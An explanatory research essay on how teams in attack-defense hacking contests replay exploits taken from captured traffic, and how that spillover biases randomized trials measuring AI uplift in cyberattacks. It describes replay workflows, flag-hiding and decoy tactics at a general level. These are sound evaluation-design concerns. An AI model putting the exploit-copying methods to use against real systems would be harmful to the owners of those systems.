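# Exploit replay from captured network traffic in attack-defense trials of AI uplift

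## How attack-defense games work and how an exploit is replayed

An attack-defense game is a capture-the-flag hacking contest in which each team defends its own copy of the same vulnerable programs and attacks the other teams' copies. The flags are secret strings, and a team proves that it broke into another team's machine by submitting that team's flag. Students and security professionals have played these games for more than twenty years. The games seem well suited to measuring how much AI helps people attack and defend computers.

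Players complicate that measurement by reusing attacks made against them. A team can record the traffic that reaches its machines, find a working attack in the recording and use it against another team. This reuse, called replay, is a normal part of the game. *Strategies Used in Capture-the-Flag Events Contributing to Team Performance* (Yam, 2016) lists it among the effective tactics at the 2014 finals of DEF CON, the best-known contest of this kind.

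### The rules of the game

Doupé, Egele and colleagues report in *Hit 'em Where it Hurts* that the contest at DEF CON, a yearly hacker conference in Las Vegas, first offered a single machine that all the players attacked at once, and whoever stole a flag first took the points. In 2002 the organizers switched to the attack-defense format, giving each team an identical copy of the whole system. Shellphish's *iCTF* describes the same arrangement in the traditional editions of a university contest that dates from 2003. Each team looks for flaws in its own copy and uses them to attack the others. Identical copies also make replay possible, because an attack that works on one copy works on every copy that nobody has repaired yet.

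The programs, called services, are usually small custom applications. At CyberChallenge.IT 2026, an Italian university contest, Kosovo Team 4 and about eighty other teams each ran four: a pirate-themed role-playing site, a marketplace for game cheats, a version of Minesweeper and a merchandise shop.

The organizers' server runs the game. In every round, which lasted two minutes at CyberChallenge.IT, it plants new flags in each team's services. It does this as a customer would, for instance by placing an order with the flag in one of the fields, and later checks that the flag is still there. *Playing a CTF*, an introduction by the organizers of another such game, ENOWARS, explains that the server holds a kind of password for each flag it has stored. Other teams don't have these passwords, so they have to find a flaw in the service to get the flags. Flags also expire. At CyberChallenge.IT they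 counted for five rounds, or ten minutes, so a team had to attack the others repeatedly to keep scoring.

Games often begin with an hour in which teams cannot reach each other's networks. ENOWARS and the Estonian game RabaCTF both do this. Players use the hour to start their machines, read the code and look for vulnerabilities. A team that finds a vulnerability can build an exploit, which is an input or program that uses the vulnerability to obtain a flag, and can also patch its own copy of the code. Patching is risky because a patch that breaks a normal function makes the server's check fail.

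Teams usually earn points for stealing flags, protecting their own, and keeping their services running, but the details vary by organizer. Order of the Overflow, which ran the 2021 DEF CON contest, gave one point per stolen flag. A team also earned a defense point for a service in each round when another team was successfully attacked through that service but the team itself was not. Uptime earned no points that year because the organizers tested every patch before installing it.

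### Why run an uplift trial in this format

Uplift is the improvement in performance that access to AI causes, compared with the same work without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several other meanings: some researchers count any gain in human performance, the UK AI Safety Institute means gains on harmful tasks, and OpenAI has applied the word to differences between versions of a model. The method varies less than the definition. A researcher randomly assigns people or teams to groups, or arms, gives AI to one arm but not the other, and compares the results. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* that such studies increasingly inform decisions about AI, so a biased estimate can lead to bad decisions.

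The research institute RAND ran a trial of this sort on hacking, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The trial set 157 participants a series of challenges and gave half of them AI tools. Most estimates of uplift in completing a whole attack were statistically insignificant, though novices completed the easiest attack 18 percentage points more often with AI than without.

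Fixed challenges like these are easy to score but quickly become outdated. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to AI agents from April 2026, which solved each one in under an hour. Agents have also solved challenges in live competition. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), a player's account from a security firm, describes a side event of one-on-one puzzle matches in which the winning team played five matches and an autonomous agent solved three of the challenges. When software can solve a puzzle nearly unaided, comparing people with and without the software mostly shows who had access to it.

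A live game leaves more room to measure skill, because its difficulty rises with the strength of the opponents, who patch their holes and bring new attacks during play. It also covers more of the job, since players must both attack and defend. In *Ten Years of iCTF* (2014), Vigna, Borgolte and colleagues, who ran the contest, valued live games for this but admitted that they are much harder to run than a set of challenges. They noted that only 8 of the 50 top contests on a well-known listing site were live. The security competitions Anthropic uses to evaluate its models include both puzzle contests and events with live attackers.

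A researcher who moves to the live game gives up separation between the participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, warns that participants who know each other or share a room may swap information about the task, which gives the control group AI help at second hand. In an attack-defense game, this can happen without anyone talking, because each attack sends a team's exploit over the network to an opponent. Statisticians call it spillover, or interference, when one team's treatment affects another team's result, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists it among the threats to any claim about what AI caused.

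### One exploit on its way from team A to team C

Team A reads the code of a service, finds a vulnerability and writes an exploit. It sends the exploit to team B's copy of the service, which returns a flag, and team A submits the flag for a point.

However, B has been recording its network traffic. RabaCTF's guide for beginners tells every team to keep a packet capture, a recording of the traffic to and from its services. Most captured traffic is harmless, so players go through it with a viewer. *Tulip* is a free viewer that Team Europe wrote for these games. It takes in new recordings as they arrive and lets players filter them by service and tag. The Friendly Maltese Citizens, the team in the SRLabs account, used Tulip at the DEF CON finals in August 2025.

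B first searches its outgoing traffic for its own flags. Flags have a fixed format (at CyberChallenge.IT, 31 capital letters or digits followed by an equals sign), so software can search for them. Tulip labels a connection FLAG_OUT when it finds a flag leaving through it, and at the finals the Friendly Maltese Citizens used that label to find connections through which opponents had stolen their flags. The label does not prove theft in every game, because the organizers' server also fetches flags as part of its checks. At ENOWARS, the router gives all incoming traffic the same sender address, so players have to look at what a message does to tell the server from an attacker.

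After finding the flag, B looks back through the earlier requests on the same connection. The exploit is among them, often mixed with routine steps such as registering an account and logging in. B doesn't need to know which request contains the exploit. It copies the whole sequence, substitutes C's address, replaces values from the old session, such as a username or login cookie, and sends the result to C. Tulip can shorten this work by generating a script that repeats a recorded attack.

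If C has not patched the hole, B gets a flag using A's discovery. If C was recording its traffic, it now has the exploit too. B then adds the script to its launcher. The Friendly Maltese Citizens had written a launcher that ran all their exploits against every team in every round and submitted the flags automatically. Kosovo Team 4's launcher generally took 45 to 70 seconds of each two-minute round to attack 80 opponents. With a launcher like these, a copied exploit scores as fast as an original one, taking up to eleven flags a round from a single service in a field of twelve teams.

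Exposure is the moment a team first has access to captured traffic containing a working exploit for a given vulnerability. Own discovery means the team found the vulnerability and built an exploit for it before receiving another team's.

### What a team can get out of captured traffic

Replay is easiest when a captured exploit works unchanged. One service at the 2025 finals, Jukebooox, was a virtual jukebox to which players uploaded songs that attacked simulated listening devices. Its first stage required knowledge of audio modulation. Nobody on the Friendly Maltese Citizens team knew enough about the subject to write an exploit quickly, so they replayed one from their captured traffic and collected flags with it. SRLabs reports that many other teams did the same. Flags collected this way are evidence only that the team or teams that first wrote the exploit understood audio modulation.

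Other captured exploits must be adapted before they work against another team. To steal from the merchandise shop at CyberChallenge.IT, an attacker had to supply an order number, which changed with every team and every round. A request copied from B's traffic would fail against C because it contained the number of an order that C's shop never took. The organizers published the current numbers for everyone, so a copier who noticed the problem could insert the right one by hand or with a short script, with little understanding of the flaw.

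In the second stage of Jukebooox, by contrast, a captured file served as a hint that led to a new exploit. Reading the code, the Friendly Maltese Citizens soon saw that the program could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, but they could not trigger the fault. They then took a sound file from another team's attack and played it on their own copy of the program, and the fault appeared. They learned after the contest that the file imitated sound waves that disturb a hard disk, and that the simulated disk had to fail at least 16 times to trigger the fault. The team built the rest of the exploit themselves, which was most of the work.

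This does not count as own discovery under the definition above, because another team's exploit reached the team before they had one of their own. It is still plainly a different achievement from the first stage, and it will be hard to classify in a trial that sorts every exploit into "found" or "copied".

A team can sometimes use captured traffic to block an attack even when it can't turn what it saw into an attack of its own. RabaCTF also recommends using captures to get ideas for filtering rules. Blocking an attack can earn points for defense, though it doesn't add to the flags a team takes. Under the 2021 DEF CON rules, a team that learned from its own traffic how to block an attack would earn a point in every round in which the attack still worked on another team. Patches also spread at DEF CON because every team can see and copy what the others have installed, and some teams plant backdoors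 in their patches to catch teams that copy them.

### Why some exploits resist copying

If traffic is encrypted, a recording of it doesn't reveal the request without the keys. The cheat marketplace at CyberChallenge.IT, for example, communicated over TLS, the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic. But the defending team owns the machine at one end of the session, so it can set up a relay that decrypts messages before passing them to the service. Kosovo Team 4 set up such a relay and wrote blocking rules for the marketplace that matched message contents, which makes sense only if the relay could read them.

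Exploits that compute something new for each target are harder to replay. In the Minesweeper service, the attacker first obtained a map of the mines on that particular board from the server, then had to include it in the message that released the flag. A map from B's board does not work on C's. Copying this attack therefore requires analysis to work out how each message depends on the reply before it.

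Attackers can also disguise the flags they steal. If an exploit encodes the flag before sending it out, a search for the flag format won't find it, no FLAG_OUT label appears, and the victim may never learn which connection to study. According to SRLabs, many teams at the DEF CON finals have special tools for obscuring their traffic, though the disguises Yam found in the 2014 traffic were trivial. In 2021, Order of the Overflow told teams that an attacker could accept half the points for a flag and keep the traffic from the victim entirely.

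The final standings don't show whether a team found the flaws it exploited or copied another team's exploits. CTFtime, a site that keeps the results of such contests, lists the Friendly Maltese Citizens eighth of twelve with 361,790 points, a single total that combines the flags they took by replaying exploits with everything they worked out themselves. If one arm of a trial has AI and the other can copy its exploits, the difference in points between them no longer measures how much AI helped in finding flaws.

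## Estimating how much replay to expect

The amount of replay in a game depends on how often teams receive working exploits in their recorded traffic and how often they copy them. The 2014 DEF CON finals are a good place to look for both, because the organizers published 285 gigabytes of recorded traffic and the scoreboard database. Yam analyzed this material for a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School.

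Twenty teams played 272 five-minute rounds over three days. They attacked four services over the network: eliza, a text-based simulation of a space economy; wdub, a web server; justify, a program that solves sets of constraints; and imap, a mail server. A fifth service ran over radio and does not appear in the recordings.

### How Yam compared the exploits

Yam first located the exploits, starting from the flags that teams had submitted. The database listed each flag with its round and victim, but stored only every other character. He searched the traffic from that round for strings that fit the known characters, then checked each candidate against a stored fingerprint of the full flag. From each flag he traced the connection back to the exploit, as a player would. For each team and service, he extracted the first exploit that had obtained a flag. His script did this in every case except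 an attack on imap, which he had to find by hand.

Yam then measured the similarity between exploits using dynamic time warping, a method for comparing series of measurements taken over time. It lines up two sequences in order, stretching or shrinking either one to fit the other, and adds up the remaining differences. He rejected byte-by-byte comparison and edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, because both treat a copy with a few extra blank lines as different even though it still works. Long exploits accumulate more differences than short ones, so he divided each result by the median length of the exploits for that service.

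This produces a distance, but someone still has to decide how small it must be for two exploits to count as similar. Yam calculated the distance for every pair of teams, plotted the results in order and looked for gaps. On eliza the lowest cluster of points ended at about 0.02, so he counted any pair at or below 0.02 as similar. He chose this threshold using the same exploits he was sorting and did not test it on pairs known to be copies or known to be independent. It can therefore separate similar exploits from dissimilar ones, but it doesn't show why they are similar.

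He then grouped the exploits by their distance from the one written by the winning team, Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP). Exploits very close to PPP's probably resemble each other too. But two exploits equally far from PPP's may have nothing in common, so the groups without PPP are less reliable.

The method failed on imap. The exploits there were mail commands padded with text that changed from one use to the next, and the distances formed no clusters. Yam sorted the exploits by hand into two groups based on the order of their commands, which is a much coarser test.

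### What the recordings contained

The table gives the groups that Yam found among the first exploits.

| Service | Teams that took a flag | Groups of similar exploits | Teams in the largest group | Round of the first theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eliza | 19 | 2 | 15 | 32 |
| wdub | 20 | 3 | 16 | 54 |
| justify | 16 | 4 | 10 | 155 |
| imap | 13 | 2 | 9 | 93 |

That makes 68 first exploits in 11 groups. If one team in each group invented the exploit and the rest copied it, 57 of the 68 exploits, or 84%, would be copies. This is about the highest share consistent with the groupings, and the true share was probably lower. Nunes and colleagues counted unique attacks rather than teams' first exploits, and found that just under 35% were shared between teams.

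The timing of scores on eliza is one reason to doubt the high figure. PPP first scored there in round 51, but four other teams in the largest group had already scored between rounds 36 and 46. Those four can't have copied a successful PPP exploit, although Yam suggests that the group's 15 teams most likely copied PPP. Teams' first thefts on eliza were also spread over more than a hundred rounds, with no sudden rush. *Defcon22 Final Traffic Analysis*, a set of slides by Jeffxx, a player from the Taiwanese team HITCON, lists the eliza exploits of HITCON and of Korean players among those that were hard to replay. Some of the 15 teams therefore probably wrote similar exploits independently, which is plausible when a flaw can be exploited in only a few ways.

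The evidence that teams could copy exploits is much stronger. Yam's counts add up to 17,689 stolen flags, of which 15,218, or 86%, left the victim's machine in plain text. Another 3% left in Base64, which anyone can decode. The flags in this game were random strings with no fixed format, so a team had to look up its own flags each round before it could search for them.

Teams also attacked far more often than they needed to. PPP needed only 76 successful attacks per round, one on each service of each opponent, but averaged about 310 attacks. Yam had expected more caution, since every attack gives the victim another chance to find the exploit. He concluded that hiding an exploit gains a team little when most of its rivals don't hide theirs, because a copier can take one of those instead.

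HITCON was an exception. Of the 1,531 flags it stole, Yam could not find 748 in the traffic, which suggests that HITCON disguised them or got them another way.

### Eight teams in one round

Timing can help distinguish replay from coincidence, and the most striking example in Yam's data is the service wdub. HITCON first took a wdub flag in round 54, and PPP in round 60. No other team scored on the service until round 63, when eight did, all using exploits from the same group as HITCON's and PPP's. Six more teams followed with exploits from that group between rounds 69 and 87.

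Players downloaded recordings of their traffic from the organizers' server and could not read it live. Jeffxx puts the lag at 15 minutes, but the slide is ambiguous. Its title, "Traffic delay 15 min", suggests that the organizers held all traffic back for that long. According to the instructions quoted below the title, however, a new file "will be deposited every 15 minutes", so the last traffic in each file might have been only moments old.

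With five-minute rounds, round 63 began 15 minutes after round 60 did. If the organizers held traffic back for 15 minutes, PPP's first successful attack became readable during round 63, and its victims had less than five minutes left in the round to find it, copy it and steal a flag. That is little time, but the wdub exploit was unusually easy to copy. The flaw was a directory traversal, in which an attacker asks a web server for a file outside the folders open to visitors, so the exploit is little more than the request itself. Jeffxx labels it "Easy replay". If the organizers instead released a file every 15 minutes, a file containing PPP's attack came out during round 63 at the latest. Releasing it to all the teams at once would also explain why so many of them started in the same round.

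A night's break can't explain the pattern. Yam places rounds 91 and 92 near the end of the first day, so rounds 54 to 63 all fell within that day. He mentions no shorter pause in his thesis, and the start and end times of every round in the organizers' database could show whether there was one.

HITCON's attack in round 54 should have become readable by about round 57, but no rush followed, possibly because HITCON had disguised its flags. It hid about half its flags over the whole game, although Yam doesn't say on which services, while over 99% of PPP's were visible. If HITCON hid its first wdub flags, its victims had no visible flags to search for until PPP attacked. Yam thinks HITCON was the likely source of the copies because it scored first, and PPP may well have learned from HITCON.

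The cluster in round 63 is consistent with replay of PPP's visible attack, but this is an inference from round numbers. Nobody has traced the exploit from PPP to the eight teams. One of them, HackingForChiMac, also took its first eliza flag in that round. It may have found two exploits in one file, or an unrelated problem may have kept it from scoring earlier. Yam also found traffic he could not explain between HackingForChiMac's machines and those of More Smoked Leet Chicken, another of the eight, and could not rule out that the two teams were cooperating. The published database names the victim of every theft, so a researcher could test the replay explanation better by checking whether PPP had stolen from each of the eight teams in round 60.

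A cluster of teams scoring for the first time is not enough to show replay, as the imap scores illustrate. HITCON took the first imap flag in round 93, raon_ASRT took one in round 110, and four more teams scored for the first time in round 113. The pattern resembles wdub's, but the first night probably fell between the first capture and the cluster, which gave every team hours to write an exploit. One of the four, Stratum Auhuur, never lost an imap flag during the game, so its recordings contained no successful imap attack to copy, though they may have contained failed attempts.

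Comparing only first exploits can also miss replay. Jeffxx's slide lists quickly finding and replaying other teams' wdub and imap exploits among the keys to winning. HITCON scored first on both services, so if the slide describes HITCON's own play, HITCON copied those exploits later in the game, after the first exploits that Yam compared.

All of this comes from a single contest among expert teams twelve years ago. Traffic viewers such as Tulip now do much of the searching that players in 2014 had to do by hand or with their own scripts, so a team today might copy an exploit like wdub's more quickly.

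### Replay by machines

Software was already playing attack-defense games and replaying exploits in 2016, when the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. Seven automated systems attacked and defended programs for 96 rounds without human help. A system had to attack by submitting a program that made an opponent's service crash in a controlled way or reveal secret data, not by stealing flags.

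The organizers expected replay. Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain that a system which only attacks does well only if its opponent is unlikely to find the exploit in the traffic and turn it around. Their scoring rule shows how much was at stake. A system's score for a service in a round was

availability × security × evaluation.

Availability was 1 for a service that worked perfectly. Security was 2 if nobody broke in and 1 if somebody did. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the share of opponents that the system successfully attacked. In a game between two systems, one that attacks without patching scores 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 (availability × security × evaluation), while its idle victim scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the victim replays the exploit, each scores 1 × 1 × 2 = 2, so they tie even though only one of them found the flaw.

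Jordan Wiens, who had helped to analyze the final, said that replay did occur in it. A reader on a security mailing list wondered whether an unusual exploit in the results was a replay of another system's work. Wiens (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, answered that replaying was "absolutely a thing", but did not confirm that particular case. Each system received what amounted to a direct feed of the traffic to its server, so it could run the recorded traffic against its own copy of a program and automatically detect which connections contained a successful exploit. Wiens does not say how often replay happened.

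Wiens also describes a decoy used by Rubeus, the system built by the defense company Raytheon. After a rival had exploited one of its services, Rubeus would swap in a similar version with a fake flaw that an attacker could reach only on processors other than those in the contest. A rival that examined the new version on other hardware would find the fake flaw and redirect its attack there. The rival then lost the points it had been earning, and Rubeus gained points for defense even though the real flaw was still open. Wiens reports that the decoy fooled rivals more than once.

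The decoy worked on systems that studied Rubeus's programs, which the rules allowed them to download, so we can't use it to estimate how often those systems replayed recorded attacks. Wiens mentions it because the same trick could stop an automated system from replaying an exploit. If a program behaves differently on the copier's test machine than in the contest, the local test gives the wrong result.

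Some exploits need changes before anyone else can use them, because their last step serves the original attacker. For example, an exploit may make the victim's machine send the flag to the attacking team's computer. Half of the teams in 2014 used such exploits at least some of the time. In *Your Exploit is Mine*, Bao, Wang and colleagues describe software they built to replace the last step automatically. They tested it on 20 exploits for 11 programs from the Cyber Grand Challenge, with five replacements for each exploit. It produced a working exploit in 88 of the 100 cases, compared with 31 for an earlier method.

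In 57 cases simple changes were enough, and the software took about 20 seconds on average. The other 31 successes took more than two and a half hours on average. In a game with five-minute rounds, a copy of the first kind could be ready within the same round, while one of the second kind would take about 31 rounds.

The 88% is a success rate for adapting exploits, which is only one step in replay. The researchers gave the software a known working exploit and the program it attacked, but a team in a game must first notice the theft and find the exploit in its traffic. The software also relied on exploits working every time they were resent, and could not handle a server that required a fresh value in each session.

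### How the prospect of replay changes play

Teams that expect others to copy them may decide not to attack. Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017), in *How Shall We Play a Game?*, built a mathematical model of this choice for two players and one vulnerability. Their model keeps own discovery separate from replay. In each round, a player who doesn't have the exploit has a chance *p* of discovering the vulnerability independently. If the opponent attacks, the player also has a chance *q* of capturing the exploit and being able to reuse it. The probability of having the exploit in the next round is therefore *p* if the opponent holds back and

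1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

if the opponent attacks.

In one of the paper's examples, the second player is poor at finding flaws (*p* = 0.01) but very good at copying attacks (*q* = 0.9). Being attacked raises that player's chance of having the exploit from 1% to about 90%. Someone who saw only the second player's next attack might conclude that the player had found the flaw itself, though it had only a 1% chance of doing so.

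The first player in this example finds flaws easily but has ten times as much to lose from an attack as it can gain from one. The best strategy for both players is to release a patch and never attack. When Bao and colleagues set *q* to zero for both players, so that neither could copy, the best strategy for both was to attack as soon as they found the flaw and keep attacking until the end. A designer who blocks replay may therefore get more attacks, as well as a clearer record of who discovered what.

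The researchers also applied the model to the Cyber Grand Challenge. In a simulation, following the model's strategy raised the score of Shellphish's third-placed system from 254,452 to 268,543 points, enough for second place. The simulation kept the other systems' moves the same as in the real final. The strategy also covered when to patch, so the extra points don't measure the value of avoiding replay alone.

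Real players may not be this calculating. The model assumes that each player knows how good the other is at finding flaws and copying exploits, and the teams at DEF CON in 2014 showed little of the restraint that is optimal in the model. Each team also faced 19 opponents, any of whom could reveal the same exploit first.

### What to measure in a pilot

Designers can't use any of these figures as the replay rate for a new trial. They can estimate that rate with a pilot that uses the same kinds of services, the same scoring and the same access to recordings as the trial.

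The basic measurement is a timeline for each team and service, showing when the team was exposed to an exploit and when it first used one against another team. A team that succeeds before exposure found the exploit itself, unless it got it another way, such as from a friend on another team. A success after exposure might be a replay, and the share of such successes gives a first upper estimate of replay. The times should be accurate to the second. In the wdub case, a difference of a few minutes determines whether a success could have been a replay, and the published tables give only round numbers.

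The organizers should make their own recordings and check that they are complete. Yam found attacks in one team's recording that were missing from the other's, possibly because the recording equipment could not keep up. Sending a few harmless test messages with known contents between machines would show how much gets lost. The organizers should also store the full text of every flag so they can search for it later and count how many stolen flags the victims could have spotted.

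A pilot also needs a few teams that attack the same services in isolation, so they cannot copy from anyone. Their exploits show how similar independent work can be, which is the comparison that Yam's threshold lacked. Their working times also help identify replay. If isolated teams usually need three hours to exploit a service, but teams in the live game tend to succeed ten minutes after exposure, replay is a much better explanation than coincidence.

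Designers should record these times separately for teams with and without AI, because the two arms will copy at different speeds if AI helps a team search its traffic and adapt what it finds, as it may. The comparison should include every exploit a team uses during the game, since a team that finds its own exploit in the morning may be replaying someone else's by the afternoon. Interviewers can also ask whether a team held back an exploit for fear that others would copy it, which recordings don't show.

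A designer will learn more from a pilot with several services than from one with a single service and many teams. If eight teams copy the same exploit from the same release of traffic, their copies count as one observation of replay rather than eight independent ones. The services should also differ in how easy their exploits are to copy, because a pilot built around a flaw like wdub's would make replay look faster and more common than it would be on a service like eliza.

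## Deciding what to measure and how replay distorts it

A pilot shows roughly how often teams copy each other, but the designer must decide separately, before the trial, whether a copied exploit should count as a success. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a sound estimate of AI's effect on a badly chosen outcome as "a credible answer to the wrong question". It recommends fixing one primary outcome in advance, matching it to the decision that the trial will inform, and not changing it after seeing the data.

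### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | Question it answers | Effect of replay |
|---|---|---|
| Own discovery | Does AI help teams find vulnerabilities and build exploits for them? | Copies don't count, but a rival's attack can arrive before a team finishes its own search |
| Any working exploit | Are teams with AI more likely to end up able to attack? | Copies count as much as discoveries |
| Speed of reuse after exposure | Does AI help teams turn a captured attack into one of their own? | Replay is what the trial measures |
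| Total score | Do teams with AI do better in the game? | Copies earn points and change other teams' points |

Replay can also distort own discovery, the natural measure for a study of finding vulnerabilities. Suppose a team without AI, working alone, would find a certain flaw in 30% of games, but in a third of those games a rival's attack reaches the team before it finds the flaw. The trial then records own discovery in only 20% of games. If teams with AI find the flaw in 50% of games, always before a rival's attack arrives, the trial records a gap of 30 percentage points, although the gap would be 20 if all teams worked alone.

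It is much easier to record whether a team had any working exploit, because a stolen flag proves that it did. The organizers don't have to find out where the exploit came from.

Comparing how fast teams reuse exploits can mislead, because AI affects which teams can be timed. A team can only be timed on copying if it was exposed to an exploit and had not already found the flaw. For example, half the teams in each arm might be strong and need 10 minutes to copy an exploit, while the other half are weak and need 30. If every strong team with AI finds the flaw itself, only the weak teams in that arm copy, and they take 30 minutes. If no team without AI finds the flaw, all the teams in that arm copy, and they take 20 minutes on average. AI then appears to slow copying by 10 minutes even though it changed no team's copying speed. A designer can avoid this by making reuse a separate task in which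 every team receives the same recording at the same time.

Total score is the figure that players care about, and the game already calculates it, but it is a weighted mixture of different skills. At the 2020 DEF CON finals, attack points made up 35% of a team's total and defense points another 35%. The remaining 30% came from separate challenges in which teams competed for the best solution (Order of the Overflow, 2020). *Principles and Guidelines* accepts a mixture as the primary outcome if the researchers justify the weights and register them in advance. Organizers choose weights to make a good contest, so a researcher who adopts their score needs another reason to think that a defense point is worth a given number of stolen flags.

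### Whether a copied exploit should count

If a trial measures whether AI helps people find vulnerabilities, replay is contamination in the ordinary sense, because a team without AI that copies an AI team's exploit gets credit for a discovery that AI may have made possible. Researchers often use "contamination" more narrowly. Paskov and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts with experience of uplift studies, reserve the term for cases where control participants get access to the AI itself, and use "spillover" when its benefits reach them indirectly, as happens with replay. Blocking AI websites for the control arm prevents contamination in this sense but does not stop an exploit that arrives over the game network.

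The opposing view is that real attackers also reuse exploits, so a trial that ignores copying leaves out part of what AI could do for them. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial by Aguirre and colleagues to learn how AI affects the offensive abilities of lower-skilled attackers, who probably depend most on other people's exploits. If AI helped them adapt a captured exploit but not find a new one, a trial that counted only exploits participants found themselves would show no uplift and miss a real danger.

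The best-documented case of such copying involves Buckeye, an espionage group that researchers have linked to the Chinese government, and the Equation Group, another that they associate with the US National Security Agency. *Buckeye*, by the security company Symantec, reports that Buckeye was using versions of Equation Group tools by March 2016, about a year before the originals leaked publicly. Symantec thinks Buckeye may have rebuilt the tools from traces in captured network traffic. It finds less technical support for a theft from a server or a leak by an insider.

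*UPSynergy* (Lechtik and Grossman, 2019) reports further signs of copying from a recording. Buckeye's tool contained fixed, seemingly arbitrary values that a developer might have taken from recorded traffic. Buckeye had also found a previously unknown Windows flaw to make the attack work on newer versions of the system, which it would not have needed if it had the Equation Group's own tools. Lechtik and Grossman believe that copying gave Buckeye the exploit for a fraction of the original cost. In the game, this would be an adapted replay with some original discovery.

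It is still an inference from the tool's contents. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity team of the EU institutions, called the case a good example of one group reusing another's weapons, but said it was unknown how Buckeye had obtained the tool. CERT-EU wrote this a few months before Lechtik and Grossman's analysis. Such cases also seem to be rare, or at least rarely noticed. In a press release published by Scoop as *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec said it had never before seen a group recover unknown exploits used against it and then use them to attack others.

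Attackers also reuse exploits without relying on captured traffic. Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* reports strong evidence that a different Chinese group, APT31, had the actual files of an Equation Group exploit. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a set of 23 iPhone exploits through three users during 2025: a surveillance company's customer, a suspected Russian espionage group and a criminal group operating from China. Google could not establish how the exploits changed hands but suspects an active second-hand market.

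These cases are good evidence that attackers reuse exploits, but much weaker evidence that they often do so by replaying attacks made against them. An attack-defense game makes replay unusually easy because every victim is also an attacker, runs the same software as its targets and can search its traffic for stolen flags. An intelligence agency that monitors its own networks may be in a similar position, but most criminals probably aren't. A trial that allows replay may therefore contain far more of it than the situation the trial is meant to represent.

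The experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed faced other forms of the same dilemma. Longer studies under realistic conditions are more prone to spillover, while short, tightly controlled ones make it easier to identify the cause of a difference but may not resemble real use. One expert working on a cybersecurity study argued for realism, asking "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?"

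What to measure should depend on who will use the result. A developer who wants to know whether a model can help find unknown flaws needs to count only the exploits that teams discovered themselves. A defender who wants to know how quickly an exploit will spread after its first use needs to measure the speed of reuse. Someone who wants to know what attackers with AI can do by any route can count every working exploit, whether discovered or copied. But that count does not make a comparison between teams in the same game valid, because teams without AI can copy exploits from teams that have it.

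### How copying changes the measured gap

A simple model shows how far copying can move the result. For a given vulnerability, let *p*₁ be the chance that a team with AI discovers it, and *p*₀ the chance for a team without AI. Let *q*₁ and *q*₀ be the chances that a team in each arm obtains a working copy if it fails to discover the vulnerability itself. As in the model by Bao and colleagues, a team can succeed by discovery or, failing that, by copying, so its chance of ending up with a working exploit is

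*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*.

If both arms are equally likely to copy after failing to discover, the difference between them is

(1 − *q*)(*p*₁ − *p*₀).

Replay shrinks the measured gap to 1 − *q* times the true gap in discovery, *p*₁ − *p*₀. If 60% of the teams that fail to discover a flaw copy an exploit for it (*q* = 0.6), the measured gap is only 40% of the true one.

The two arms may well copy at different rates. The table shows three cases in which AI raises the chance of discovery from 0.3 to 0.5, a true gap of 0.20.

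| *q*₁ (with AI) | *q*₀ (without AI) | Success with AI | Success without AI | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.86 | −0.21 |

In every row, AI gives teams the same amount of help in discovering flaws. But a researcher who looked only at working exploits could conclude that AI helps a little, helps a lot or does harm, depending on the row.

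*Principles and Guidelines* gives an example of spillover in which an employee with AI shares AI-generated templates with colleagues in the control group, which shrinks the measured effect. The first row of the table follows this pattern. It would be a mistake, though, to assume that replay always makes an estimate too small and that a large measured effect is therefore safe. Rearranging the model shows why:

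measured gap = (1 − *q*₀)(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁)(*q*₁ − *q*₀).

The first term is the discovery gap, reduced by copying. The second is the difference in copying, which matters only for the AI teams that failed to discover the flaw. When *q*₁ is 0.9 and *q*₀ is 0.4, the terms are 0.12 and 0.25, so about two-thirds of the measured gap comes from AI teams being better at copying. When *q*₁ is 0.3 and *q*₀ is 0.8, the terms are 0.04 and −0.25, so the measured gap is negative even though AI teams discover the flaw more often.

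A smaller difference in copying can also reverse the result. If *q*₀ is 0.8, the teams without AI appear to do better whenever *q*₁ is below 0.72. The errors can also cancel. If *q*₀ is 0.4 and *q*₁ is 0.56, the measured gap equals the true gap of 0.20, even though many teams in both arms are copying. A plausible result is therefore not evidence that replay had little effect on the measurement.

If AI makes copying easier, *q*₁ will be higher than *q*₀. But it could be lower, because a team without AI may give up on finding flaws and put its best people on the recordings, while a team with AI keeps its own on the code.

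Even when both arms copy equally well, copying increases the number of teams the trial needs. Detecting a gap of 0.08 between success rates of 0.80 and 0.72 takes about five times as many teams as detecting a gap of 0.20 between 0.5 and 0.3. That calculation treats the teams' results as independent, which they are not if the teams copy from each other, so the number needed is probably higher.

### How exposure depends on who else has AI

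*q* is fixed in the model, but a team can copy an exploit only if someone else has found the vulnerability and used it. Whether that has happened depends partly on how many rivals have AI.

Consider a game of ten teams, five of them with AI, and a hard vulnerability that a team with AI discovers with a chance of 0.05 and a team without AI with a chance of 0.02. Assume for simplicity that the teams' discoveries are independent and that any team that finds the flaw attacks all the others with it. A team without AI has five rivals with AI and four without. The chance that at least one of them finds the flaw is

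1 − 0.95⁵ × 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.29.

If nobody in the game had AI, the same team would have nine rivals without it, and the chance would be

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17.

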